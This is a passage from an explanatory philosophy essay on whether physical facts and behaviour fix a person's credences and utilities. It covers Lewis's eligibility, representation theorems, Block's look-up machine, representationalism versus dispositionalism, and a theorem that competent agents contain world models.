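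Elliott warns that "interpretivism" is a confusing label for Lewis, because many philosophers use it for the view that only a person's evidence and behaviour matter. Lewis rejected that view, and in a 1991 letter he called his 1974 essay "too behaviouristic". But the postscript says that to believe something is to be assigned that belief by the best scheme for one's kind. Lewis is an interpretationist in that sense, and also a functionalist.

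The commuter whose preferences come from separate habits is a difficult case for Lewis. By Maher's test, she has a credence of 0.3 in rain. Lewis also requires a state that realises her credences, but he lets one large state realise them all, so her habits taken together might qualify. Whether they do depends partly on what happens when she hears the worrying forecast. If it changes what she does about umbrellas, picnics and washing lines in the ways we would expect from a credence of 0.46, then her habits together behave much as a system of beliefs should. If she has to acquire each new habit separately, they don't, even though all her preferences fitted a credence of 0.3 before the forecast.

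## Whether physical facts fix one assignment of credences and utilities

If the commuter has an inner state with the typical causes and effects of a system of beliefs and desires, then on Lewis's view she has credences and utilities, but this doesn't settle which ones. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argued that if we consider only how beliefs and desires relate to evidence and behaviour, many systems will fit a person equally well, some of them bizarre. He concluded that a theory of belief and desire must also restrict what people can believe and want.

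### A belief offset by a desire

Lewis only sketched the argument, and Elliott fills in the steps in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*. We sort all possible worlds into cells. Two worlds share a cell if the person has exactly the same sensory evidence and behaves in exactly the same way throughout her life in both, however else the worlds differ.

Imagine a planet so distant that nothing the commuter ever perceives or does depends on whether anything lives there. One interpreter gives her a credence of 0.1 that the planet is inhabited and says she hopes it is. A second gives her a credence of 0.9 that it is inhabited and says she hopes it isn't. The table shows the utilities they ascribe to her.

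| What she does and experiences | First: inhabited (0.1) | First: lifeless (0.9) | Second: inhabited (0.9) | Second: lifeless (0.1) | Average for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the umbrella, dry day | 19 | 9 | 9 | 19 | 10 |
| Leaves the umbrella, rain | 9 | −1 | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| Takes the umbrella | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 6 |

For the first row, the first interpreter calculates 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 9 = 10, and the second calculates 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 19 = 10. Since the averages are the same as before, both interpreters value leaving the umbrella at 7 and taking it at 6, so they agree about what she will do this morning.

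The interpreters will also agree for the rest of her life. When she receives new evidence, each interpreter discards the cells that the evidence rules out and rescales the others. This never changes the proportions within a cell, because all the worlds in a cell contain the same evidence. For both interpreters, the worrying forecast raises her credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.46 and doesn't change the credence each assigns her about the planet.

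We can't settle the matter by asking her, because her answer is another piece of behaviour. If she says "It's probably lifeless", the first interpreter takes this to be sincere. The second has to find some other reason for her to make those sounds, but he can do so without changing the credences and utilities he assigns her. Both interpreters assign the same expected utility to everything she could say, so if one finds that saying this is best for her, the other does too.

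Few people care about distant planets, but the same method applies to anything that makes no difference to a person's evidence or behaviour. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, mention J. Robert G. Williams's "bubble" interpretations, on which a person has almost no confidence that anything happens outside her immediate surroundings and doesn't care whether it does. The commuter would set off for work as usual while doubting that other cities existed.

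The argument assumes that her basic desires never change, which Lewis called a dire oversimplification. Elliott points out that if desires changed in ways that depended on beliefs, two interpretations that agree today could disagree later. For example, someone who is confident that her partner loves her may come to care more about his welfare. But Elliott doubts that our desires change systematically enough to remove the problem.

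If belief and desire are separate inner states, like the two compartments in the robot Robo, we can ask what would happen if one changed and the other stayed the same. According to Elliott, this could in principle exclude some of the bizarre interpretations, because the beliefs they assign would have different effects when combined with other desires. But it can't exclude the second interpretation of the commuter. If that interpreter swaps "inhabited" and "lifeless" in every possible setting of both states, his predictions will always match.

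### Eligibility

Lewis's remedy was to treat some beliefs and desires as more *eligible* than others. If two interpretations fit a person's evidence and behaviour equally well, we should prefer the one whose contents are more eligible. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* collects the passages where Lewis mentions three kinds of limit, all of which he thought belonged to folk psychology.

- *Basic desires*: people can want very different things, but "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible".
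- *Starting opinions*: some hypotheses are more plausible than others before any evidence comes in. We shouldn't interpret someone as having always expected the future to be unlike the past.
- *Natural contents*: an emerald is "grue" if, roughly, it is green and someone has examined it, or blue and nobody has. Everyone who has seen only green emeralds has also seen only grue ones, but we shouldn't interpret them as expecting the next emerald to be grue, and therefore blue until someone examines it.

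Elliott compares eligibility to the fixed points that set the zero and unit of a temperature scale. The comparison is helpful but incomplete. We could have chosen other fixed points without saying anything false about the weather, but if we preferred the bubble interpretation of the commuter to an ordinary one, we would be wrong about what she believes.

Eligibility easily rules out the bubble interpretation, since it is unreasonable for someone with the commuter's experience to doubt that other cities exist. But an ordinary interpretation will fit any state that the bubble interpretation fits. If the more eligible interpretation is always correct, nobody could have the beliefs and desires that the bubble interpretation describes. Lewis accepted this consequence because he thought that some combinations of probabilities and utilities don't correspond to any possible state of mind.

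It is less clear what eligibility implies about the planet. A credence of 0.9 that it is inhabited may be too high for someone with no evidence, but plenty of people are confident that there is life elsewhere. Hoping that there isn't would be a little odd, but intelligible. To choose between the two interpreters, we would need a theory that ranks intelligible attitudes as well as excluding unintelligible ones. Elliott notes that Lewis thought eligibility would probably rule out enough interpretations, but that Lewis gave little argument for this and said little about what the limits were.

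### Why the theorems do not remove the problem

Lewis knew Ramsey's and Savage's theorems, which seem to show that an agent's choices can determine her credences and utilities. If they do, it is hard to see why he needed eligibility.

One explanation is that Lewis used Jeffrey's theory, which leaves credences partly open anyway. But Elliott points out that philosophers have constructed similar arguments for causal decision theory and for a wide range of theories like Savage's. Another explanation is that the theorems assume an implausibly rich set of options. Elliott replies that how rich the set must be depends on how many differences the agent cares about. Someone who distinguishes only two or three consequences could have all the options Savage requires, and Lewis's argument would still apply to her.

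Elliott's own explanation is that Lewis and the theorems start from different facts. The theorems start from a complete ranking of options, and to obtain one from choices, we need to know what the commuter would choose if she had *other options*. Lewis considers what she would do if she had *other evidence*, because this is part of the causal role of her beliefs.

Suppose she can also take a taxi, which is worth 8 to her whatever the weather. She takes the taxi, so we don't observe that she prefers leaving the umbrella, at 7, to taking it, at 6. The usual proposal is to ask what she would choose if there were no taxis. If she didn't know that there were none, she would try to call one. If she learned that every taxi was booked, she might conclude that other people expected rain, and her credence in rain might rise to 0.5. Leaving the umbrella would then be worth 5, so she would take it. Her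 choice in that situation would be the opposite of her present preference. (Elliott's example is a cyclist who learns that he can't change lanes, infers that the rider coming towards him can't either, and stops.)

We could isolate her present preference only by giving her evidence that she will either leave the umbrella or take it, and nothing more. No sight or sound provides exactly that evidence. Elliott concludes that the underdetermination is worse than Lewis thought. Facts about what people would do given other evidence leave most of their preferences among their own possible actions unsettled, along with their opinions about distant planets.

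In this argument he grants that we already know what a person's options are. If we have only a physical description of her movements, we don't know this either. We can observe that the commuter's hand doesn't close round the handle of the thing by the door. We have described this as a choice between staying dry with an umbrella and risking a soaking without one, and on that description her credence in rain must be below 0.4. But suppose she thinks the thing by the door is a parasol that lets the rain through. Then she expects that if she takes it and it rains, she will get soaked with her hands full, an outcome worth −1.

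| Option as she sees it | Rain (credence 0.9) | Dry (credence 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the parasol | −1 | 6 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 6 = −0.3 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 |

She leaves the umbrella although she is almost sure it will rain. Her hand moves the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from its movement which outcomes she has in mind. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make a similar point about Savage's theory. Whoever applies it constructs the sets of states, consequences and acts, and these may not match how the agent sees her situation. When we describe the commuter as choosing the act that leads to a soaking if it rains and free hands if it stays dry, we have already ascribed beliefs to her.

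### Davidson's uninterpreted sentences

Donald Davidson saw this difficulty more clearly than Lewis did in 1974. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, he rejected Ramsey's method for radical interpretation because it requires offering a person gambles described in a language she understands, which we could do only if we already knew what her words mean. His alternative has four steps.

1. Take many pairs of sentences in the person's language and find out which sentence in each pair she would rather have true, without knowing what any of them means.
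2. Use her preferences to identify a connective that means "not both … and …". Logicians call this the Sheffer stroke, and we can define "not", "and" and "or" by means of it.
3. Apply the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem to her sentences instead of to propositions. This gives each sentence a credence and a utility, and so indicates which sentences she holds true.
4. Assign meanings to the sentences so that as many as possible of those she holds true are in fact true.

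The averaging axiom in Jeffrey's theory gives some idea of how preferences could reveal a connective. "Not both s and s" is equivalent to "not s". By the averaging axiom, if s is better than a sentence that is bound to be true, "not s" must be worse than it. The interpreter can therefore look for a connective that moves a sentence to the other side of this neutral point whenever she joins the sentence to itself. (This test isn't sufficient, because "neither … nor …" would also pass it.)

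Davidson's proposal is ingenious because the interpreter uses the structure of someone's preferences to learn the structure of her language. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are right to find the first step puzzling. Suppose we show the commuter two cards with sentences on them, and she touches one. She may have picked the sentence she wants to be true or the sentence she believes. If we count the touch as a choice to make a sentence true, we assume that she thinks touching the card will have that effect. So Davidson needs to know what she takes herself to be doing with the sentences, even though he doesn't need to know what they mean.

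Włodek Rabinowicz pointed out that Bolker's theorem also requires more propositions than any human language has sentences, even if the language has infinitely many.

Jeffrey's theory allows more than one assignment of credences and utilities to fit the same preferences. The third step therefore does too, and this affects the meanings we assign in the fourth. Suppose two interpreters agree about all of the commuter's preferences, but one gives her credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two sentences and the other gives her 0.4 and 0.6. If people hold a sentence true when their credence in it is above 0.5, the interpreters disagree about which of the two she holds true. One will look for a meaning that makes the first sentence true and the other for a meaning that makes the second true, so they may also translate her words differently.

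### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson generalise these difficulties into a trilemma for anyone who hopes to use an existing representation theorem to derive a person's beliefs from physical facts. Each theorem has at least one of three defects: it leaves the person's beliefs underdetermined, requires preferences that nobody has, or uses input that the physical facts don't supply.

Jeffrey's theory has the first defect, because an agent's preferences may not determine which of two propositions she is more confident of. One example is Karla, who considers two propositions: that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. She is plausibly more confident of one than of the other, but an interpreter who knew all her preferences might be unable to tell which.

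Two interpreters can agree about all of Karla's preferences, yet one can say that she is more confident about London and the other that she is more confident about Copenhagen. Two interpreters of the commuter could disagree in the same way about whether she thought a sunny or an overcast day more likely.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson claim that such a reversal is possible for any two logically independent propositions, unless Karla is nearly certain that both are false or nearly indifferent to them. This claim seems too strong, because interpreters can't disagree about the relative probabilities of equally good propositions. So their example works only if Karla cares which city gets the snow. But people care about many of the things they have opinions on, so the problem remains serious.

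They add that Lewis's preference for natural contents doesn't help. Both interpreters ascribe opinions about snow, cities and careers. They differ only in the numbers, and neither set of numbers is more natural than the other. This is right about naturalness, but Lewis's other limits could still help. For example, if Karla had read that it snows more often in Copenhagen, it would be more reasonable for her to expect snow there.

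Savage's theorem avoids this looseness but has the second defect. It requires preferences among acts that have the same consequence in every state, and many of these are impossible. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that two such acts are enough. But suppose Karla thinks that a meteorite might soon kill everyone. She must still rank an act whose consequence would be the same whether the meteorite struck or humanity survived for another 200,000 years. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object to this requirement as part of an account of what beliefs are, not as mathematics, because it would imply that someone with no view about such acts has no beliefs.

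A theorem that Richard Bradley proved in 1998 illustrates the third defect. He removed the looseness in Jeffrey's theory by adding preferences about conditionals. A dinner guest might rather learn that if there is chicken, there will be white wine, than learn that if there is beef, there will be beer. Such preferences are ordinary, so Bradley's theory doesn't seem to demand too much of people. But we can't observe these preferences in the guest's choices. If we offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, her choice will show only which meal she prefers. Davidson can't easily use this theorem either. Bradley's conditionals are not truth-functional (their truth doesn't depend only on whether their parts are true), so an interpreter can't define them using the Sheffer stroke.

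James Joyce's theorem has the same limitation, because it adds a ranking of propositions by confidence that we can't derive from preferences. Joyce and Bradley weren't trying to derive minds from physics, so this isn't a criticism of their theorems.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that anyone will find a better theorem, because the interpreter needs conditions on preferences that every believer satisfies and that determine what each of them believes. Weak conditions determine little more than the products of probability and utility, and the conditions that determine more are too demanding or too hard to observe.

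### Solving for everything at once

Elliott replies in *Radical Misinterpretation* that this objection does not apply to Lewis's theory, because Lewis never tried to derive preferences from choices and then beliefs from preferences. Lewis also used evidence and limits on what it is reasonable to believe, and he would have had little reason to do so if he had thought preferences were enough.

Elliott also answers the second part of the trilemma well by distinguishing the conditions in a theorem from those in the decision theory it is about. Jeffrey's theorem requires propositions that we can divide endlessly, but his theory requires only that at least one pair of probability and utility functions fits the agent's preferences. The commuter can satisfy the theory even if she has opinions about only a few things, so someone who uses decision theory to say what beliefs are doesn't have to claim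 that she satisfies every condition in the theorem.

In the third part, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that we can't start with Lewis's Principle of Charity, because to apply it we would already have to know the content of Karla's evidence and what she believed before she received it. Elliott replies that we don't need to know any mental facts before we begin, because we can work out experiences, options, beliefs and desires together. For example, a state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, but a worse one if it doesn't go on to produce the beliefs and behaviour we would expect of someone who has seen something round.

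The same applies to the parasol. If the commuter has used the thing by the door to keep off the rain every week for years, it would be unreasonable for her to think that it lets the rain through. Elliott takes a more extreme example from Williams. An "option-fatalist" is always certain that she has only one option, which is whatever she then does. Interpreting people as option-fatalists makes anything they do trivially rational, since the only option is always the best one. But nobody with a normal life and reasonable starting opinions would come to believe that they only ever have one option.

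Solving for several unknowns together isn't circular. If x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, we can work out that x = 7 and y = 3 without knowing either number first. But if we have only the first equation, there are infinitely many solutions, and solving for x and y together doesn't reduce their number. Elliott has explained why an interpreter doesn't need mental facts as input, but not why there should be only one solution. He relies, as Lewis did, on limits to what is reasonable to rule out the others, and nobody has yet stated those limits in detail. He also thinks that evidence and behaviour determine even less than Lewis supposed, so the limits must rule out more assignments.

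In 1974 Lewis conjectured that no two interpretations could both satisfy all the principles perfectly. If two did, he said, this would show only that we hadn't found all the principles yet. This is sensible as advice to keep looking for principles. Lewis later compared folk psychology to grammar, and a linguist whose rules allow two readings of a sentence that has only one will look for another rule.

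But the linguist can check a proposed rule against other sentences. We could always get a single interpretation by adding an arbitrary rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest credence in rain. To count as one of Lewis's principles, a rule must already be part of how we understand people. We have some reason to expect such a rule against the bubble interpretation, since everyone finds it absurd. But it's hard to believe that folk psychology contains an undiscovered rule giving the commuter a credence of 0.3 in rain rather than 0.31.

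### When there may be no fact to find

Perhaps nothing about the commuter makes one of these numbers correct. If two interpretations are equally good by every legitimate standard, we could say that her state of mind is indeterminate where they differ, though what they agree on is still true of her. If the best interpretations give her credences in rain between 0.25 and 0.35, she is definitely more confident of a dry day than of rain, but she has no exact credence in either.

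The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes W. V. O. Quine's example of a translator who hears a speaker say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The translator could take the word to refer to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. Each is present whenever the other is, so the speaker's assent to the one-word sentence doesn't decide between the two translations. Quine concluded that there is no fact, even a hidden one, about which translation is correct.

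Davidson, Quine's student, also accepted indeterminacy, and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note, critics doubt that it is so harmless. The two temperature scales can describe the same temperature, but the two interpretations of Karla disagree about whether she thinks snow more likely in London or in Copenhagen. Dennett is more willing to accept a tie between interpretations that disagree in this way.

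Lewis also allowed some indeterminacy, as in the case of a compulsive thief whose desires may be so confused that no single description of them is right. But if an interpretation left more open than the person's state of mind did, he would again have said that a principle was missing. His position therefore assumes that we can sometimes tell that an attitude is determinate before we have a theory that determines it.

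Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume this as well. They grant that Karla may have no exact degree of belief about rain, and that a correct interpretation would reflect this. They object that radical interpretation fails if she *does* have a determinate opinion that the physical facts and the principles of interpretation don't settle. The conclusion follows, but only if there are such opinions. Someone who thinks that a belief is just whatever the best interpretation assigns can deny that Karla has any opinion that the best interpretations leave open.

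They could reply that the burden of proof is on interpretationists, who claim that physical facts, together with principles we can know by reflection, entail what each person believes. If the only principles interpretationists can state leave most comparisons of confidence open, they haven't supported that claim, and they shouldn't be able to rescue it by calling every opinion they fail to derive indeterminate. This complaint is fair in Karla's case, because most people who had lived in both cities would know which they thought more likely to have snow, and would say so without hesitation.

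But an interpreter can also use our reasons for thinking that Karla has a definite opinion. She has seen more snow in Copenhagen, says that she expects it there, and would be surprised if it snowed only in London. All of this depends on physical facts about her, including facts about her brain, and a representation theorem that takes only her preferences as input leaves out most of it. So the failure of the existing theorems doesn't show that the physical facts fail to determine her opinion. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson don't claim that it does, since they object to one argument for physicalism, not to physicalism itself.

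Who has to give an explanation therefore seems to depend on the kind of opinion. If a person's history, speech and surprise all support attributing the same opinion to her, an interpretationist who calls her opinion indeterminate has to explain why we should disregard that evidence. The critic has to explain what having one opinion rather than another consists in when nothing else about her would differ. The commuter's credence in rain calls for both explanations, since plenty of evidence counts against 0.6 and perhaps none counts against 0.31.

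## Whether the right behaviour is enough without the right inner organisation

Suppose a single interpretation fits everything the commuter does and everything she would do in other circumstances. Some philosophers think something could behave exactly this way and still have no beliefs.

### Replies stored in advance

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, taking turns of one sentence each, and keep those in which the second party always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent character, they imagine how one person would answer, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine looks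 for conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and so on.

If the programmers have made no mistakes, the machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But he adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because it does only the most elementary processing.

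The machine could do more than type. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such pictures, and so only finitely many series of a given length. Programmers could in principle list every series and store a movement for each, which would produce a robot that acts like a person in every situation.

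Christopher Peacocke described a similar case in *Sense and Content* (1983). A computer on Mars controls a human-looking body by radio. The computer stores a list of what a typical person would do after each possible history of stimulation. If a person controlled the body, we could say that the thoughts behind its behaviour were that person's, but here nobody is thinking them.

If such a body replaced the commuter, it would leave the umbrella this morning and take it after a worrying forecast, just as she would. We can state the argument as follows:

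1. A look-up machine could do everything the commuter does, and everything she would do in other circumstances.
2. The machine has no beliefs or desires.
3. If behaviour and dispositions to behave settle who is correctly interpretable as having beliefs and desires, the machine is as interpretable as the commuter.
4. Therefore, being interpretable on the basis of behaviour and dispositions to behave isn't sufficient for having beliefs and desires.

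Block argues that the machine lacks intelligence, by which he means thought or reason. The premise that it has no beliefs goes a little further. Most people would agree that something incapable of thought has no beliefs about the weather, but Dennett might not, since he grants half a dozen beliefs to a thermostat.

Block claims only that some ways of producing the right behaviour are too simple to count as thinking, not that a thinker must process information as we do. If we had traded and exchanged films with Martians for years, and then learned that their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours, he thinks it would be chauvinism to conclude that they weren't intelligent.

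### A table larger than the universe

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. There would then be (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

Block also describes a smaller version, in which the programmers store just one reply to each thing the other person might say. Only that person's sentences then multiply the possibilities, but with 10^15 possible sentences at each of 50 turns, the table still needs (10^15)^50 = 10^750 entries for the last reply alone. By the sixth question, it already has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

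A machine with a much simpler task than conversation would have the same problem. Suppose the commuter hears one of ten forecasts each morning and decides whether to take her umbrella using all the forecasts she has ever heard, because she is learning how far to trust them. After 80 mornings, a table of her possible histories would need 10^80 entries. A device that kept a running estimate of the forecaster's reliability might need to store only a few numbers.

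This reply suits Dennett, who thinks that only a system with a complicated inner organisation could be as versatile as a person. Block credits him with a version of it, which Dennett gave in 1978 when he responded to an earlier draft of Block's paper. Dennett proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly *in a way that averts an exponential explosion of search*. The look-up machine doesn't meet this condition.

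Block has three answers. First, he thinks a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a theory of what intelligence is. Second, he says Dennett's amendment is a condition on the machine's inner processing, so it concedes that behaviour isn't all that matters. Third, he asks what "averts" means. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, a look-up machine with some memory-saving tricks might pass a reasonable test. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might fail, since our own brains may only postpone it.

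Block adds that a computer could imitate a person by calculating the movements of all the particles in her body. It might do this for a year as easily as for an hour, because it would only have to keep solving the same equations. He thinks this computer is "arguably" not intelligent either, but admits he hasn't given the full argument.

Dennett's reply shows why behaviour is such good evidence of inner organisation. Anything we meet that behaves like the commuter over many years must be doing something cleverer than looking up its next move. But if Peacocke's body did exist, its behaviour would contain the same patterns as hers, and we could predict it just as well from the intentional stance. Dennett would have to say that it had her beliefs, or make inner processing part of what it is to have them. Saying that it had her beliefs would not be absurd, since it's hard to know how far to trust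 our intuitions about a table with 10^750 entries.

### Including the inner causes

Lewis can agree that the look-up machine is possible and has no beliefs, because he interprets inner states by their typical causes and effects. When the commuter hears the worrying forecast, it changes an inner state that affects what she does about umbrellas, picnics and washing lines. In the machine, the entry for taking the umbrella after that forecast has no influence on the entry for bringing in the washing, and the programmers could have changed either without changing the other.

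This doesn't quite exclude the machine, because all its later behaviour depends on one state, the place it has reached in the table. The forecast moves it to a new place, and from there it takes the umbrella and brings in the washing. Lewis allows a single large state to realise all of a person's beliefs, so perhaps this place could realise all of the machine's. Some functionalists would find that hard to deny. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, observes that functionalists and behaviourists can be similar in spirit. The simplest version of functionalism identifies mental states with the total states of a machine and defines those states by a table that includes inputs and outputs, and the look-up machine has many such states.

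A better reason to exclude the look-up machine is that its place in the table would also have to realise all its desires. Nobody could repeat the Robo experiment on it, because each place in the table only leads to a next move, and no part of the machine stays the same while its desires change. If, as Elliott thinks, credences and utilities are separate factors that together produce preferences, the machine has neither.

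Lewis's own essays weaken this answer, since he also says that a partial state can be as large as everything a person believes *and wants*. To rule out the machine, he would have to insist that beliefs and desires are more separate than that remark requires.

### Sentences in the head

Fodor's theory excludes the machine more decisively. On his view, the commuter believes it will rain only if she has an inner sentence with that meaning, stored where it can guide her reasoning and actions. Philosophers often call this place the "belief box".

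One of his arguments concerns how thoughts cause other thoughts. The commuter believes that if it rains, the washing will get wet. When she comes to believe that it will rain, this causes her to conclude that the washing will get wet, which follows from the two beliefs. It isn't obvious how a physical process could produce the conclusions that follow logically from a person's beliefs. Computers suggest an answer. A program can take strings of symbols of the forms "if P then Q" and "P" and produce "Q", responding only to the symbols' shapes. If beliefs are inner sentences, the brain could do the same.

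Fodor's other argument is that thought is systematic and productive. Anyone who can think that Sally met Harry can also think that Harry met Sally, and anyone who can think that 1 + 1 = 2 can also think that 2 + 1 = 3, that 3 + 1 = 4 and so on without limit. We would expect this if thoughts were built from reusable parts, as sentences are. The look-up machine could talk as if its thoughts were systematic, but only because its programmers had included all the right entries.

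These arguments support the claim that our thoughts have reusable parts, but they don't show that the parts are like words. Any map that can show Collingwood east of Fitzroy could also show Fitzroy east of Collingwood. Anyone who says our thoughts are like maps still has to explain how we think things that are hard to draw, such as the thought that the picnic will be indoors if it rains.

In *Against Dispositionalism* (2018), Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend the view that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that psychologists discover which relation it is by learning how people acquire, store and change beliefs. For example, suppose people keep relying on a claim after they accept its retraction. If each belief is a stored item, we could explain this by saying that the retraction added a new item without deleting the old one. If a belief is only a pattern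 of dispositions, it is less clear how to explain it.

They were criticising Eric Schwitzgebel, whose *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) sets out the opposing view. For Schwitzgebel, to believe that it will rain is to have dispositions close enough to those we associate with that belief. These include dispositions to take an umbrella, to feel surprise if the day stays dry, and to draw conclusions about a planned picnic. Since some of these dispositions concern conscious experience, Schwitzgebel can agree with Block about the look-up machine. If it feels nothing, it lacks many of the dispositions of someone who expects rain, however well it imitates the rest.

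The two sides describe mixed cases differently. Suppose the commuter's office moved last week. She gives everyone the new address, but on half the mornings she walks to the old building. A representationalist can say that she has stored the belief that the office moved and sometimes fails to retrieve it. Schwitzgebel would say that she is somewhere between believing it and not believing it, and that once we have described her dispositions, there is nothing more to learn about whether she believes it. In a more recent essay, *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he objects that representationalists like Fodor commit themselves to doubtful claims about the architecture of the mind, such as the claim that each ordinary belief is a separate item.

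Schwitzgebel denies that believing is having an inner representation, but he can accept that there are such representations and that they might explain why people have the dispositions they do. Block's Martians seem to support him. If they felt, reasoned and acted as we do but used something like maps where we use sentences, it would be strange to say they had no beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could still be right that human beliefs are relations to structured representations, and that we need these representations to explain how people change their minds.

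### Believing an inner sentence to degree 0.3

A sentence is either in the belief box or not, but the commuter's credence in rain is 0.3. Perhaps she fully believes a different sentence, "The probability of rain is 0.3". Rowbottom (2021), in *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?*, objects that young children act more confidently on some beliefs than on others before they have any grasp of probability. A boy may walk but refuse to run across a bridge with a glass floor, and then run across a wooden one without hesitation.

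Schwitzgebel raised two difficulties for Fodor's view. First, if we have a low or middling degree of belief in every proposition we haven't settled, we seem to need a representation of each one. Second, representationalists already find it hard to explain how a belief gets its content, and degrees of belief make this harder. If the belief that a cow is there is, roughly, the one that cows normally cause, it is unclear what normally causes a belief to degree 0.4 that a cow is there.

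Rowbottom answers the first difficulty by separating the representation from the attitude. The commuter needs only one inner sentence about rain, whether she believes it, disbelieves it or has a credence of 0.3 in it. She needs no inner sentence for the many propositions she has never considered, because she can be disposed to form one, and a degree of belief in it, when the question comes up. You were disposed to believe that half of 888,888,888,888 is 444,444,444,444 before you read it here, but you had probably never represented either number.

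He treats most conditional credences in the same way. The commuter's credence in rain would rise to 0.46 if she heard the worrying forecast, but she doesn't have to store a sentence about rain given the forecast. It is enough that, if she came to believe the forecast had been broadcast, she would be disposed to believe to degree 0.46 that it will rain. This greatly reduces the number of inner sentences she needs.

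Rowbottom says that a degree of belief gets its content in the same way as a full belief, and that the degree depends on the evidence. Someone who sees a large animal lying down in the distance may have a credence of 0.4 that it is a cow and a higher credence that it is a bull. If she is desperate to find a cow and short of time, she may look elsewhere first.

This is a good answer to the worry about clutter, but it leaves open what gives the inner sentence a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.6. The words are the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in how the rest of the system uses the sentence. Besides sentences, Fodor's theory therefore needs something that varies by degree, perhaps the strength of a connection, and we would have to identify it by its effects on choice, as Robo's observers did. On Rowbottom's proposal, much of the commuter's belief system is also dispositional. He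 leaves open whether a credence she formed yesterday and isn't using now is a stored representation or only a disposition to form it again.

### What competence requires

Block's machine shows, at most, that the right behaviour doesn't logically require the right inner organisation. On the related question of what behaviour must reveal, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at reaching its goals, we can work out from its choices alone approximately how its environment behaves.

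"World model" has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues mean a set of estimates, one for each state, action and possible next state, of the probability that taking the action in the first state leads to the second. They make the following assumptions:

- *The environment* has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in.
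- *The agent* has a policy, a rule that gives one definite action for each goal and each history of what has happened so far.
- *The goals* are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and alert her".
- *Competence*: for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, it does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent.

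The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a drinks machine gives tea with a probability of 0.3 each time a robot presses the button, and coffee otherwise. We ask the robot to raise one arm and then press the button ten times. It succeeds if it raises its left arm and gets *at most* r teas, or raises its right arm and gets *more than* r teas. The arm it raises shows which outcome it is aiming for. The table gives its chances of success for different values of r.

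| r | Chance of at most r teas | Chance of more than r teas | Best first movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right arm |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right arm |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left arm |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left arm |

A perfect robot switches arms at r = 3, so we estimate the probability of tea as 0.3. If tea had a probability of 0.6, the robot would switch at r = 6. A less competent robot might switch too early or too late. If δ is 0.4, the robot could also raise its left arm at r = 2, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62. We would then estimate the probability as 0.2.

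In general, if P is the true probability and P̂ is our estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. If n is 10,001, it is at most about 0.007. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9) reveals the probability to within about 0.02 if it can manage goals of length 10,001. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error could be nearly five times P, so the agent may know very little about such events.

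Richens and colleagues also show that the result fails for agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent's policy can be optimal and yet compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1.

The theorem requires competence at every goal of a given length, which is demanding, although the proof uses only a few of these goals. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

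Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to agents that can't always see which state they are in. Oddly, the second extension means that we can recover the probabilities from an agent's policy even if every state looks the same to it. Such an agent needs competence only to choose its opening signal. After that, it can succeed as often as possible by moving at random, and it may reach the goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that if we defined the goals by what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

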